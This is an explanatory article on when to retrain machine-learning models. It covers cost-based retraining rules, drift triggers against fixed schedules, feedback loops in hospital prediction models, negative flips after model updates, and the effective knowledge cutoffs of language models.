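Let p be the probability that the model is stale. Waiting costs p × 100,000 euros on average, and retraining costs 20,000 euros either way. Retraining is therefore cheaper when

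p > 20,000 / 100,000 = 0.2.

The bank should retrain even if the model is probably fine, as long as the chance that it is stale exceeds one in five.

Katz states the same rule as P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost. Churn cost includes computing, staff time and the risk of deploying a new model, while bias cost is the loss from keeping an outdated one. In one example, the churn cost is about $1,000 and outdated forecasts cost $500 a day, so retraining pays if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days.

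A second version of the formula gives the same answer. Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, sets the threshold at c_churn / (c_churn + c_wait), where each cost is an excess loss, meaning how much more the wrong choice costs than the right one. Retraining a model that is fine wastes 20,000 euros, and waiting when the model is stale costs 80,000 euros more than retraining would have, so the threshold is 20,000 / (20,000 + 80,000), again 0.2. Using the full 100,000 euros for c_wait would give 0.17, which is too low.

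The rule depends on several assumptions, and some of them matter a great deal:

- A shift has to mean staleness. Growth in online purchases does not if no better model exists.
- Retraining has to remove the whole problem. If it would prevent only 60% of the extra mistakes, the threshold rises to 20,000 / 60,000, or 0.33.
- The probability has to be realistic. A drift detector's p-value is not the probability that the model is stale, so the bank has to estimate that from past alarms and their outcomes.
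- The bank has to decide now, with no option of waiting for more evidence.

The last assumption can reverse the decision. Suppose p is 0.3, a stale model costs 1,000 euros a day, and labels arriving within a week will show whether the model is stale. Under the simple rule, the bank should retrain now, for 20,000 euros. If it waits for the labels, it pays 27,000 euros if the model is stale (7,000 for the week and 20,000 to retrain) and nothing if the model is fine. The expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 27,000 = 8,100 euros, less than half the cost of retraining now. Ignoring the cost of the labels, immediate retraining is better only if p exceeds 0.74. Katz acknowledges in the second paper that a full treatment of waiting can move the threshold.

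That paper also gives a rule for staleness that varies in degree, which is to retrain when the expected loss from waiting one more period exceeds the cost of retraining. But one period can be too short a horizon. With monthly periods, the rule would never justify spending 20,000 euros to retrain a model that loses 12,000 euros a month, although the retraining would pay for itself in under two months if the gain lasted.

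### Costs over many periods

Regol and colleagues add up the costs over a whole series of decisions. In each of T periods, the operator either retrains at cost c or keeps the latest model. The model then makes N predictions, and each mistake costs e. Write err(s, t) for the error rate in period t of a model trained in period s, and s(t) for the period of the latest retraining. The total cost is

C = c × (number of retrainings) + eN × Σ err(s(t), t),

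where the sum runs over all the periods. Dividing by eN leaves a single cost ratio:

C / eN = α × (number of retrainings) + Σ err(s(t), t), with α = c / (eN).

If the bank screens 100,000 purchases a month and a mistake costs 10 euros on average, eN is one million euros. If retraining costs 20,000 euros, α is 0.02, so retraining once costs as much as two extra percentage points of error for one month. In the earlier example of new fraud tactics, the model was 1.2 percentage points worse than an attainable replacement. Retraining would pay for itself after 0.02 / 0.012 months, or about seven weeks, so it would not pay for itself if the fraudsters changed tactics every month.

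Regol and colleagues also derive a limit on how many retrainings the best schedule can contain. Let L be the most that the error rate in any period can change when the model is trained one period later. If r* is the number of retrainings in the cheapest schedule, then

r* ≤ T − √(α/L).

Take T = 12 months and L = 0.04, and suppose retraining costs the bank four million euros, so that α = 4. The square root of 4/0.04 is 10, so the limit allows two retrainings, but the best schedule has none. In month t, a model trained that month is t months newer than the original, so its error is lower by at most 0.04t. Retraining every month would save at most 0.04 × (1 + 2 + … + 12) = 0.04 × 78 = 3.12 over the year. No other schedule can save more, and even one retraining costs 4.

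The limit is loose here because its proof makes generous allowances. A single retraining can save at most 0.04 × 42 = 1.68, in month 6 or 7, so retraining cannot be worth its cost once α exceeds 1.68. The published formula still allows one retraining until α exceeds 4.84. When α is small, the formula can be too strict. With one period, L = 0.04 and α = 0.02, it allows no retraining (1 − √0.5 is about 0.3), although retraining could save 0.04 at a cost of 0.02. The proof supports a limit one higher, T + 1 − √(α/L).

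In practice, an operator has to estimate L from past models. On one synthetic dataset, Regol and colleagues set L to the largest change they had observed. The formula then ruled out retraining only when α was above 0.96, although the best schedule included no retraining once α reached about 0.5.

### Forecasting the savings

To choose a schedule, the operator needs the error rates of future models on future data. Regol and colleagues' method, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF), predicts them with a simple linear regression fitted to the error rates of earlier models. Its inputs are the training date, the test date, the time between them and the recent change in the average inputs. UPF treats each forecast as a range of possible values and calculates the total cost with and without retraining now. It recommends retraining if the 95th percentile of the cost, a pessimistic estimate,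 is lower with retraining. On five of six datasets, this cautious version did better than one that used the median.

They tested UPF on five real datasets and two synthetic ones, with about seven earlier periods to learn from and eight in which to decide whether to retrain. Averaged over a range of values of α, UPF had the lowest total cost on six of the seven datasets. On the other, which covered flight delays, an older method was slightly better. UPF's advantage varied a lot. On wildlife photographs its cost score was 3.05, against 3.74 for the next best method and 2.50 for a schedule chosen with perfect knowledge of the future. On restaurant and hotel reviews it scored 0.1293 against 0.1294, a difference too small to matter.

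Results for electricity prices show why the cost ratio matters. At α = 0.9, the best schedule never retrained, and UPF retrained 0.1 times on average. At α = 0.1, the best schedule retrained 5.6 times and UPF 2.5 times. ADWIN retrained once on average in both cases, because it has no setting for cost. UPF needs only a rough value of α. In a test on one dataset, α had to be badly wrong before the total cost rose by more than 1%.

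The older method is CARA, the Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm of Mahadevan and Mathioudakis. It estimates staleness from the cases users ask about. For each query, CARA measures the model's mistakes on recent labelled cases, giving more weight to cases similar to the query, and subtracts the same measure computed on the model's training data. The operator states the cost of retraining in the same units. For example, if five seconds of training are worth 150 wrong answers, the cost is 150. One version of CARA retrains when estimated staleness crosses a threshold, another when accumulated staleness does, and a third at fixed intervals. Each version picks the threshold or interval that would have had the lowest cost on past data.

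The table shows how much more several retraining rules cost than the best possible schedule, averaged over a range of retraining costs. The "one-batch rule" is to retrain whenever the estimated staleness cost of the current data batch exceeds the retraining cost.

| Dataset | CARA (threshold) | One-batch rule | ADWIN | DDM | Never retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 8% | 11% | 286% | 157% | 17% |
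| Flight delays | 6% | 9% | 86% | 100% | 141% |
| Forest cover | 26% | 26% | 74% | 57% | 189% |
| Synthetic gradual drift | 46% | 185% | 109% | 116% | 351% |

The untuned one-batch rule did nearly as well as CARA on the real datasets but much worse under gradual drift. When drift is gradual, the loss in any one batch may be too small to trigger retraining, even though the losses add up. On the electricity price data, never retraining had a far lower cost than retraining whenever either drift detector signaled drift.

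These percentages overstate CARA's advantage because they use its own estimate of staleness, which the detectors are not designed to minimise. CARA also saved money partly by allowing more mistakes. On electricity prices, it averaged 68% accuracy with 2.4 retrainings, compared with 72% and 20 retrainings for ADWIN, and 73% and 11.6 retrainings for DDM.

CARA measures a form of degradation by taking the difference between one model's mistakes on new and old data. Regol and colleagues criticise it for assuming that the task stays equally hard. However, they left out the subtraction when they tested CARA against UPF, so their results are for a modified version.

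### Schedules against triggers

Dasari compared schedules, error thresholds and ADWIN as rules for when to retrain. Each rule could trigger at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. A new model took effect only after a delay, during which the old one kept making predictions and no other retraining could start. The study covers 3,933 runs on synthetic data, network intrusion records and loan records. In the synthetic data, the correct answers began to change halfway through a stream of 10,000 cases, either abruptly, gradually or back and forth every 1,000 cases.

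The largest difference came from whether the model made a small correction to its parameters after every labelled case. When it did, all three retraining rules finished within 1.5 percentage points of never retraining, and none of 54 comparisons between policies met Dasari's standard for a difference of practical importance. Even a delay of 2,050 cases before a new model arrived had no measurable effect, because the small corrections had already adapted the old one.

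When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, the choice of rule mattered. These are the average accuracies on the synthetic data after drift began:

| Rule | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule clearly performed best under abrupt and gradual drift. Under recurring drift, where a fixed interval matches the changes only by luck, it scored four points lower than the error threshold, but the difference was not statistically significant. The schedule also had the highest average accuracy on the intrusion data (84%, against 76% for the error threshold and 71% for ADWIN) and on the loan data (70%, against 67% for the error threshold and 69% for ADWIN).

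The error threshold lost because it used up its budget too early. With short delays, nothing was left when the drift began and retraining would have helped. Dasari set the threshold at 27% because the normal error rate was 23.8% and varied little between runs. But the rule used only the last 200 cases, and the error rate in a sample that small has a standard error of about 3 points. An unchanged model would cross the threshold in roughly one window out of seven, so at least one false alarm was almost certain in the 25 separate windows before the drift.

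Longer delays improved this rule's accuracy. Under abrupt drift, it rose from 49% with the shortest delays in the main experiment to 72% with the longest, because a retraining in progress blocked further false alarms and left some of the budget for later.

ADWIN had the opposite problem under gradual drift. It used only 30% of its budget because the error rate rose too slowly to produce a sharp contrast between older and newer cases. A fixed schedule can also leave part of the budget unused. For example, a budget of 20 retrainings over 10,000 cases allows one every 500 cases. If each takes 520 cases to complete, every second one has to be skipped, and the operator gets only ten.

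Dasari recommends retraining frozen models on a schedule by default. The evidence is narrow despite the many runs, because all the models were linear, every label arrived immediately, and every retraining cost the same. Late labels would make triggered retraining less effective, but they would also weaken the case for correcting the model after every purchase.

The choice of data also makes retraining look more valuable than it usually is. Dasari kept only datasets in which drift clearly reduced performance. This ruled out three of five candidates, including the 428-feature fraud dataset, where drift had done no consistent harm. Dasari also added artificial drift to the intrusion and loan records. On the intrusion data, a model that was never retrained answered a yes-or-no question correctly only 29% of the time. The drift must have reversed many of the correct answers, and few deployed models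 face drift that severe.

### Triggers tuned to cost

*RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a retraining trigger that becomes stricter after each update, so that small fluctuations in error cannot use up the budget. The rule keeps a running total, Q, of resource use above the budget. Suppose an update uses 1 unit and the budget allows one update every ten steps. Each update then raises Q by 0.9, and each step without one lowers it by 0.1, to a minimum of zero. The model is updated only when the estimated benefit, multiplied by a weight that the operator chooses, exceeds Q + 0.4. After a first update this threshold is 1.3, and it takes nine steps without another update to fall back to 0.4. A large jump in error can still trigger an update before then.

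This rule beat four simpler policies on four benchmark datasets. But in its basic form, each update is a single small training step, so a bank that must validate and approve every new version can't assume the same benefit.

Katz's second paper gives more direct evidence for triggers over schedules. It simulates a frozen forecasting model alongside a "shadow" copy that keeps learning from new data. The trigger measures how far apart the two have moved, allowing for the separation that occurs even when nothing has changed. Katz tuned both the trigger and the schedule to minimise the combined cost of retraining and worse forecasts. The trigger had a lower combined cost in all 72 combinations of drift and cost, by 32% on average. When nothing changed, the trigger led to 1.4 retrainings in 200 periods, compared with 47 under the tuned schedule.

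Katz and Dasari disagree partly because Dasari tuned the triggers to avoid false alarms and react quickly to abrupt drift, while Katz tuned them to minimise cost. Katz also had no fixed budget that early mistakes could exhaust. But the simulation favoured the trigger, since the model had the correct mathematical form and the shadow copy was free.

Katz's results also show that applying the cost formula literally can cost more than using a crude but well-tuned rule if the savings are estimated poorly. One version of the trigger, which compared an estimate of the expected loss from waiting with the cost of retraining, usually beat the schedule. But in 66 of the 72 combinations it cost more than CUSUM, a classic method that adds up the accuracy gap between the two models until the total crosses a limit. The simple trigger with a tuned threshold beat CUSUM in 58 of the 72.

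The best time to retrain also depends on how long changes last. In *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift*, Beytur, de Veciana and colleagues prove this for sudden changes and a limited training budget. If a pattern's expected remaining life shrinks as it ages, the operator should train at full capacity as soon as the pattern appears. A month-long sale is an example, since each day leaves less time to benefit from a new model. If the expected remaining life grows with age, the operator should wait. For instance, most new fraud tricks might disappear within days, while those that survive a month last a year. Neither case favours a fixed schedule, but the proof assumes that the operator notices each change almost immediately.

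### When retraining means a new frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The cost formula still applies to replacing such a model, but nearly every term changes.

The cost c is much larger for large language models because it includes a long training run, safety tests and a new release. Regol and colleagues therefore treat these models as a case of high α. But α is c divided by eN, and a popular assistant answers an enormous number of requests, so a high c does not guarantee a high α. The supplier pays for training, while each customer pays to retest its own software. A supplier that counts only its own costs will therefore replace models more often than is best for the supplier and its customers as a whole.

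The probability of a shift, p, matters less here because some facts are certain to have changed since a language model was trained, so p is close to 1 for questions about current events. The cost of keeping the old model is still uncertain, and patches can reduce it. If web search prevents 90% of a 100,000-euro loss, the remaining loss is 10,000 euros, so a 20,000-euro retraining isn't worth it even when the model is certainly out of date.

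No single error rate covers a general-purpose model, so the operator needs a separate value of e for each kind of mistake, and some of these values are matters of judgement. Katz notes that when people dispute the costs, the formula can show where they disagree but cannot settle the dispute.

The savings are also harder to forecast. UPF learned from a series of similar models, whereas successive frontier models differ in size, training methods and data. Regol and colleagues suggest using scaling laws, formulas fitted to earlier training runs. In one that they cite, a language model's loss is proportional to the amount of training data raised to the power −0.095, so doubling the data lowers the loss by about 6%. This formula estimates the benefit of adding more data of the same kind, but not the benefit of learning about last month's events.

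Training an existing model further can be far cheaper than training a new one. Cursor's frequent retraining of its coding model makes sense only if α is very small. Katz points out that when updates are nearly continuous, developers must decide how much the model should learn from each observation rather than when to retrain it.

For a customer, c is mainly the cost of testing the successor. Suppose the company that sorts letters with Haiku 4.5 handles 10,000 letters a month, and each misdirected letter costs it 2 euros. If testing and switching cost 3,000 euros, α is 0.15. A successor that cuts the error rate from 5% to 4% saves 200 euros a month, so the switch pays for itself in 15 months if the two models are priced the same. If the supplier will retire the old model sooner than that, the company has to pay for the tests anyway, so switching early costs little extra.

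## How retraining can harm a working model

The cost calculations above mostly assume that a retrained model will be at least as good as the one it replaces. Newer data usually help when the world has changed independently of the model, but they can do harm when the deployed model has changed the data, because the new model then learns from the effects of the old one's predictions. Even a new model with a lower error rate makes some mistakes that the old one did not, which causes trouble for people and software that had adjusted to the old one.

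### When predictions change the records

In a hypothetical example, an intensive-care model flags 1,000 patients because of a pattern in their blood pressure and blood tests. With ordinary care, 300 of them would die. The alerts bring extra care, which saves 200, so the hospital's records show 100 deaths. A model retrained on those records assigns the pattern a 10% risk of death. If that is no higher than the average patient's risk on the ward, the new model stops flagging the pattern, the extra care stops, and deaths return to 300.

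The records are accurate, but they give the death rate among patients who received extra care, and clinicians need to know the death rate without it. Ordinary monitoring makes the problem worse, because the share of alerts followed by a death has fallen from 30% to 10% and the model appears to have degraded. A rule that retrains when errors rise would replace the model because the care its alerts prompted had prevented deaths.

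Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, call such a change in the recorded outcome a label inversion. They simulated its effects with about 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston. In the main test, they divided the Boston records into ten equal periods and trained a model on the first to predict death. They simulated deploying it in the next period by changing the outcome of some correctly flagged patients from death to survival, then retrained it and repeated the process in later periods. After each retraining, they reset the alert threshold so that the model still caught 90% of deaths.

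Even when the alerts prevented only 5% of the deaths they predicted, one retraining cut the model's specificity, the share of survivors it leaves unflagged, from 0.44 to 0.27. False alarms rose from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, in the version published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. The harm appeared as false alarms because the simulation reset the threshold each time. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, so a hospital that kept its old threshold would probably have seen missed deaths instead.

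Prevented deaths may not explain the whole drop in specificity. The simulation also assumes that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rates as safe come to harm because staff rely on that rating. Deaths among people who look healthy are hard to predict, and a model that has to catch 90% of all deaths must flag many more patients to find them. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when alerts prevented 5% of predicted deaths, and to 0.41 when they prevented 50%. If prevention were the main cause, increasing it tenfold should have lowered specificity by more than a further 0.07. Vaid and colleagues, however, maintain that retraining impairs the model even with little or no such neglect.

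A feedback loop can also run the other way, when a false prediction makes itself true. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. The doctor believes it and gives painkillers instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The death is recorded as if the prediction had been right, and the model retrained on that record makes more mistakes like it. The researchers simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care stays from 1996 to 2019, with a death rate of about 10%. Whenever the model raised a false alarm and the doctor trusted it, they changed the patient's outcome to death.

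A model trained on the first two years and never updated did much worse than one updated every year on correct records, but better than one updated every year inside the loop. Yearly retraining therefore helped or hurt depending on what had influenced the labels, which is direct evidence against the premise that newer data make a better model.

The simulation is a deliberate worst case, as Adam and colleagues acknowledge. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, a doctor who followed every alert would cause 180 extra deaths among 900 patients who should have survived, and a hospital would surely notice. Doctors who trusted only some of the alerts slowed the loop considerably. Two of the findings matter even for much weaker loops:

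- For a logistic regression, the usual summary measure, AUROC, stayed level while false alarms kept increasing. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, so it takes no account of where the alert threshold lies.
- Refitting the model on the past year alone was among the worst ways to update it. Earlier research on the same hospital had found it the best way, because it adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system. Drift from outside is a reason to discard old data, while a feedback loop is a reason to keep them.

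### Several models in one hospital

A deployed model can also spoil the training data for a different model built later. In a second simulation, Vaid and colleagues had a hospital use a model that predicts acute kidney injury, then train a new model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When the first model's alerts prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths were no longer in the records, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. The harm is smaller than in the retraining test, but the team building the new model may not know that the first model exists.

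In the third simulation, the kidney model and the death model ran side by side. When a doctor acts on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes, and the other model's prediction, based on the earlier condition, becomes outdated. When doctors acted on 10% of correct alerts, 118 of 23,053 kidney predictions and 141 of the death predictions became outdated. At 75%, the numbers were 5,841 and 6,962. The death model's effective accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.35, though this measure counts every outdated prediction as a failure, even those that would still have come true. Retraining does not solve this problem, which requires new measurements and new predictions after each change in treatment.

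Vaid argues in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* that the findings apply to predictive models in general. A bank has the same problem if it blocks a suspicious purchase, suffers no loss and records the purchase as harmless.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, supply a general theory. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Write θ for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises when that model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on a case z. Repeated retraining then means

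θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can move per unit of change in the parameters, γ is the least curvature of the loss around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data do. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that product is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

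The hospital example shows both outcomes. Suppose that clinicians give more care the higher the predicted risk, so that

actual death rate = 30% − k × predicted risk,

where k measures how effective that care is. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal and ε is k, so the condition is simply k < 1. For k = 0.5, a first model that predicts 30% leads to a death rate of 15%. The retrained model predicts 15%, and 22.5% die. The next predictions are 22.5%, 18.75% and so on, closing in on 20%. For k = 1, the predictions jump between 30% and 0% for ever. A hard alert threshold can cause the same jumping, since a tiny change in predicted risk then switches the extra care on or off.

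Retraining can settle on a stable model that is worse for patients. With k = 0.5, the stable model predicts a risk of 20% and 20% of patients die, so its predictions are perfectly calibrated. The original model predicted 30%, which looked like a gross overestimate when only 15% died. Retraining made the predictions more accurate but led to five more deaths per hundred patients.

Perdomo and colleagues also define the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces. In this example it predicts 27.5%, and 16.25% die. Fewer die than under the stable model, but only by coincidence, because the definition is based on prediction errors, not deaths.

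A credit-scoring simulation used records of 18,357 people, who could alter three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer to the bank. Repeated retraining settled on a stable model within a few rounds when people responded weakly to the model, but failed to settle when they responded strongly. Taking one small training step per round also led to a stable model when responses were weak, even though none of the settings met the theory's condition for that method. Real systems may therefore be more stable than the theorems can guarantee.

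Later work has extended the theory. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem in terms of a model's predictions instead of its parameters, which suits neural networks better. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved that retraining settles in a broader class of problems when it uses data from several earlier rounds. In the hospital example with k = 1, training on the last two periods together stops the predictions from jumping, and they settle at 15%. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), standard retraining still has no guarantee of convergence if any of the original conditions fails.

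### Remedies and their limits

The cleanest remedy is to withhold the alerts for a random group of flagged patients and train on what happens to them. In the first example, withholding alerts for 50 of every 1,000 flagged patients would lead to 15 deaths in that group instead of 5. Those ten additional deaths are hard to defend once a hospital knows that the alerts work, but withholding alerts is easier to defend while a model is being introduced, when nobody knows yet and some wards have to wait their turn anyway. A bank has more freedom, since it can let through a random 1% of the purchases it would normally block and cover the fraud losses. Adam and colleagues doubt that clinics would accept randomised decisions, because doctors would lose trust in a system that treats two similar patients differently.

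Vaid and colleagues urge hospitals to record which predictions clinicians acted on and when. They concede that a hospital without such a log would have to stop using the model until it had built one. The log also does not say how to train the next model. They tried two ways of using it:

- Adding an input that marks patients whose care had changed because of an earlier prediction. The models relied on this input too heavily and did worse on new patients.
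- Removing those patients from the training data. This makes deaths, already rare, rarer still.

In the retraining test, these corrections mostly restored the area under the precision-recall curve but did not restore specificity. In the test with two linked outcomes, they made no noticeable difference once the first model was in heavy and effective use.

Adam and colleagues had more success with removing data. In their simulation, dropping every new case that the old model had flagged came closest to an ideal correction that removed exactly the false labels. This worked partly because they kept the original training data, which still contained untouched examples of high-risk patients. If the risk in that group later changes for some other reason, a model trained this way will not reflect the change. Early detection also matters. In one test with only 100 original training cases, the false-alarm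 rate had risen from 20% to 46% by the time a statistical check detected the loop. With 1,000 original cases, the rate at detection was still 19%.

Causal adjustment uses the log to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. If clinicians gave extra care to 800 of the 1,000 flagged patients, the outcomes of the other 200 are evidence about the risk of death without that care. But if the clinicians passed over the patients who looked healthiest, perhaps only 40 of the 200 died, and a naive estimate of that risk would be 20% instead of the true 30% for all the flagged patients. An analyst can correct for this only if the records contain whatever the clinicians saw. If the clinicians gave extra care to every flagged patient, there is no comparison group, and no statistical method can make up for that.

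### Better on average, worse on particular cases

Retraining can do harm even when the data are sound. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. Out of every 100 cases, the two models might compare like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 85 | 5 |
| Old model wrong | 7 | 3 |

The five cases that went from right to wrong are negative flips, and the seven that went from wrong to right are positive flips. The gain in accuracy is the difference between the two, so the same gain can come with few flips or many. A rise from 90% to 92% is compatible with any negative flip rate from 0% to 8%. Here, five of the new model's eight mistakes are ones nobody has seen before.

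Counting flips requires running both models on the same labelled cases. On 1,000 cases, this example would give 50 negative flips and 70 positive ones. That difference could still be due to chance, since a standard test for paired results puts it just short of significance at the 5% level. The operator would therefore know about 50 new mistakes before knowing whether the new model was better. Language models often give different answers to the same question on different runs, so an operator should also compare two runs of the old model to find out how many flips are due to randomness.

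Retraining can cause flips even without new data. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting parameters. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. This implies that replacing one with the other would leave accuracy unchanged but produce about 5.2% negative flips, images the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Many sets of parameters achieve nearly the same error rate, and ordinary training does not select for one that errs on the same cases as the old model.

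### People who have learned the old mistakes

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) explain why a new mistake can do more harm than an old one. In their example, a doctor uses a 95% accurate model to predict which patients will return to hospital, and has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts the predictions for those patients, so the decisions may get worse.

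They tested the idea in a game with paid online workers. In each of 150 rounds, an AI assistant judged whether an object was defective, and the player either accepted its answer or spent time working out the right one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. The assistant was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, players had to learn where it failed, for example on blue squares.

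Halfway through the game, the assistant's accuracy rose to 85%. Some players got a compatible update, after which the assistant failed only on, for example, small blue squares, and they earned more. Others got an update that introduced new kinds of mistakes, and they did worse than if the assistant had never improved. Players could relearn where the assistant failed because they saw the result immediately after each round, but a doctor who waits weeks to see whether a patient returns would relearn more slowly.

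Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility, the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right (85 out of 90, or 94%, in the table above). They trained models for three high-stakes tasks on 200 cases and then on 5,000. For predicting deaths in hospital, AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 40%. That figure is puzzlingly low, because if the old model was right in two thirds of cases, the new model could be right in at most 60%. Going from 200 training cases to 5,000 is also a more drastic change than most updates. The 40% figure is less well supported than the general finding that training for accuracy alone does not preserve the old model's successes.

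### Training a compatible successor

The obvious remedy is to penalise new mistakes during training. Bansal and colleagues added a term to the loss for errors on cases the old model got right. They found that this could improve compatibility somewhat with almost no loss of accuracy, but that further improvement reduced accuracy. Yan and colleagues used focal distillation, which penalises the new model for departing from the old model's outputs and gives six times as much weight to cases the old model got right. They compared this with using an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged, for both the old and the new model.

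| Update | Method | New model's error | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network trained again | None | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| | Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| | Ensemble | 26.0% | 1.7% |
| Larger network | None | 25.9% | 4.9% |
| | Focal distillation | 26.5% | 2.9% |
| | Ensemble | 22.2% | 1.6% |
| Larger network and more data | None | 23.8% | 3.6% |
| | Focal distillation | 27.9% | 2.4% |
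| | Ensemble | 22.0% | 2.7% |

Focal distillation is well worth using in the first two cases. In the third, which is closest to a real upgrade, it avoids 1.1 negative flips per 100 images but adds 4.1 errors overall. That is worthwhile only if a new mistake does more than four and a half times as much harm as one the old model also made. The ensembles avoid this trade-off but need up to 16 networks to answer each request, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical at scale.

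*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Apple, extended the idea to language models. It considers developers who adapt a general model to one task by training an adapter, a small set of additional parameters. When the supplier releases a new base model, the developer trains a new adapter, and negative flips appear even if the training procedure is unchanged. The paper's method trains the new adapter further on the task's own examples. Where the adapted model already predicts the correct next piece of text, this training pulls it towards the new model's outputs. Where it does not, the training pulls it towards the old model's outputs. In updates such as the one from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the method removed at most 40% of negative flips.

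Echterhoff and colleagues also count cases in which the old and new models are both wrong but in different ways, because users may have found ways to cope with the old error. For tasks without a single right answer, such as summaries, they score both outputs against a reference and report how often the new model scores lower and by how much. These measures will probably stay useful longer than the experimental results, which came from models of at most seven billion parameters, far smaller than current frontier models.

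Research on the problem continues, for example in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the notion to security, where a successor can lose robustness on an input that the old model handled safely even under attack. (Language models can lose safeguards in a similar way.)

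All these methods require control over how the successor is trained or run. The company that sorts letters with Haiku 4.5 doesn't have that control over Haiku 5.5. But it can run both models on a few thousand stored letters, look for departments whose letters the new model misdirects, and keep sending those letters to the old model as long as Anthropic offers it.

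## Knowledge cutoffs in language models

A new language model brings new mistakes, so replacing one requires a good reason. An old knowledge cutoff may not be enough. The published date is easy to look up, but it is only a rough guide to a model's knowledge, and a model that can search the web may not need recent information in its training data.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

A model's stated cutoff is the date its supplier gives for the end of its training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) contrast this with the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source that the model matches best. Each source of text, such as Wikipedia or the tax code, has its own effective cutoff. A user who asks about tax may therefore get the 2022 rules from a model with a stated cutoff in 2023.

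To find effective cutoffs for Wikipedia, Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well several open models predicted the text of each version. The training data of one model, RedPajama, included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Yet it was best at predicting versions from around mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues give two causes:

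- Web crawls contain old copies. Many developers train on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and a crawl from 2023 includes Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023.
- Duplicate removal is unreliable. Developers try to delete repeated text, but their software misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers, so old articles survive in many versions while the official new copy appears once. Successful removal can also move the effective cutoff back. Models trained on a dataset called the Pile matched its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia closely because its makers had deliberately included that copy three times. Removing the repeats gave a model with an earlier effective cutoff.

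Another cause is that people go on writing about an event for years, so a web crawl contains little about recent events. In *TiC-LM*, a study from Apple, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained small models on successive monthly crawls. The models were often best at predicting a given month's Wikipedia facts only after training on crawls from years later.

In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested current models on 200 questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. The questions cover economic policy, industries and markets in China and the United States, and each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. They fitted a curve to each model's monthly accuracy that starts at a high level, declines and ends at a low level. For each model, the table gives the first month at the low level and the range that contained the middle 90% of estimates when they resampled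 the questions.

| Model | Stated cutoff | First month at low level | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 16, 2026 | June 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March–July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024–April 2025 |

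If GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge had ended on its stated date, it would have reached the low level in March 2026. The estimate is three months later, though its range includes March. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also warns that knowledge can run a few months past the stated date and treats the release date as the only firm upper limit.

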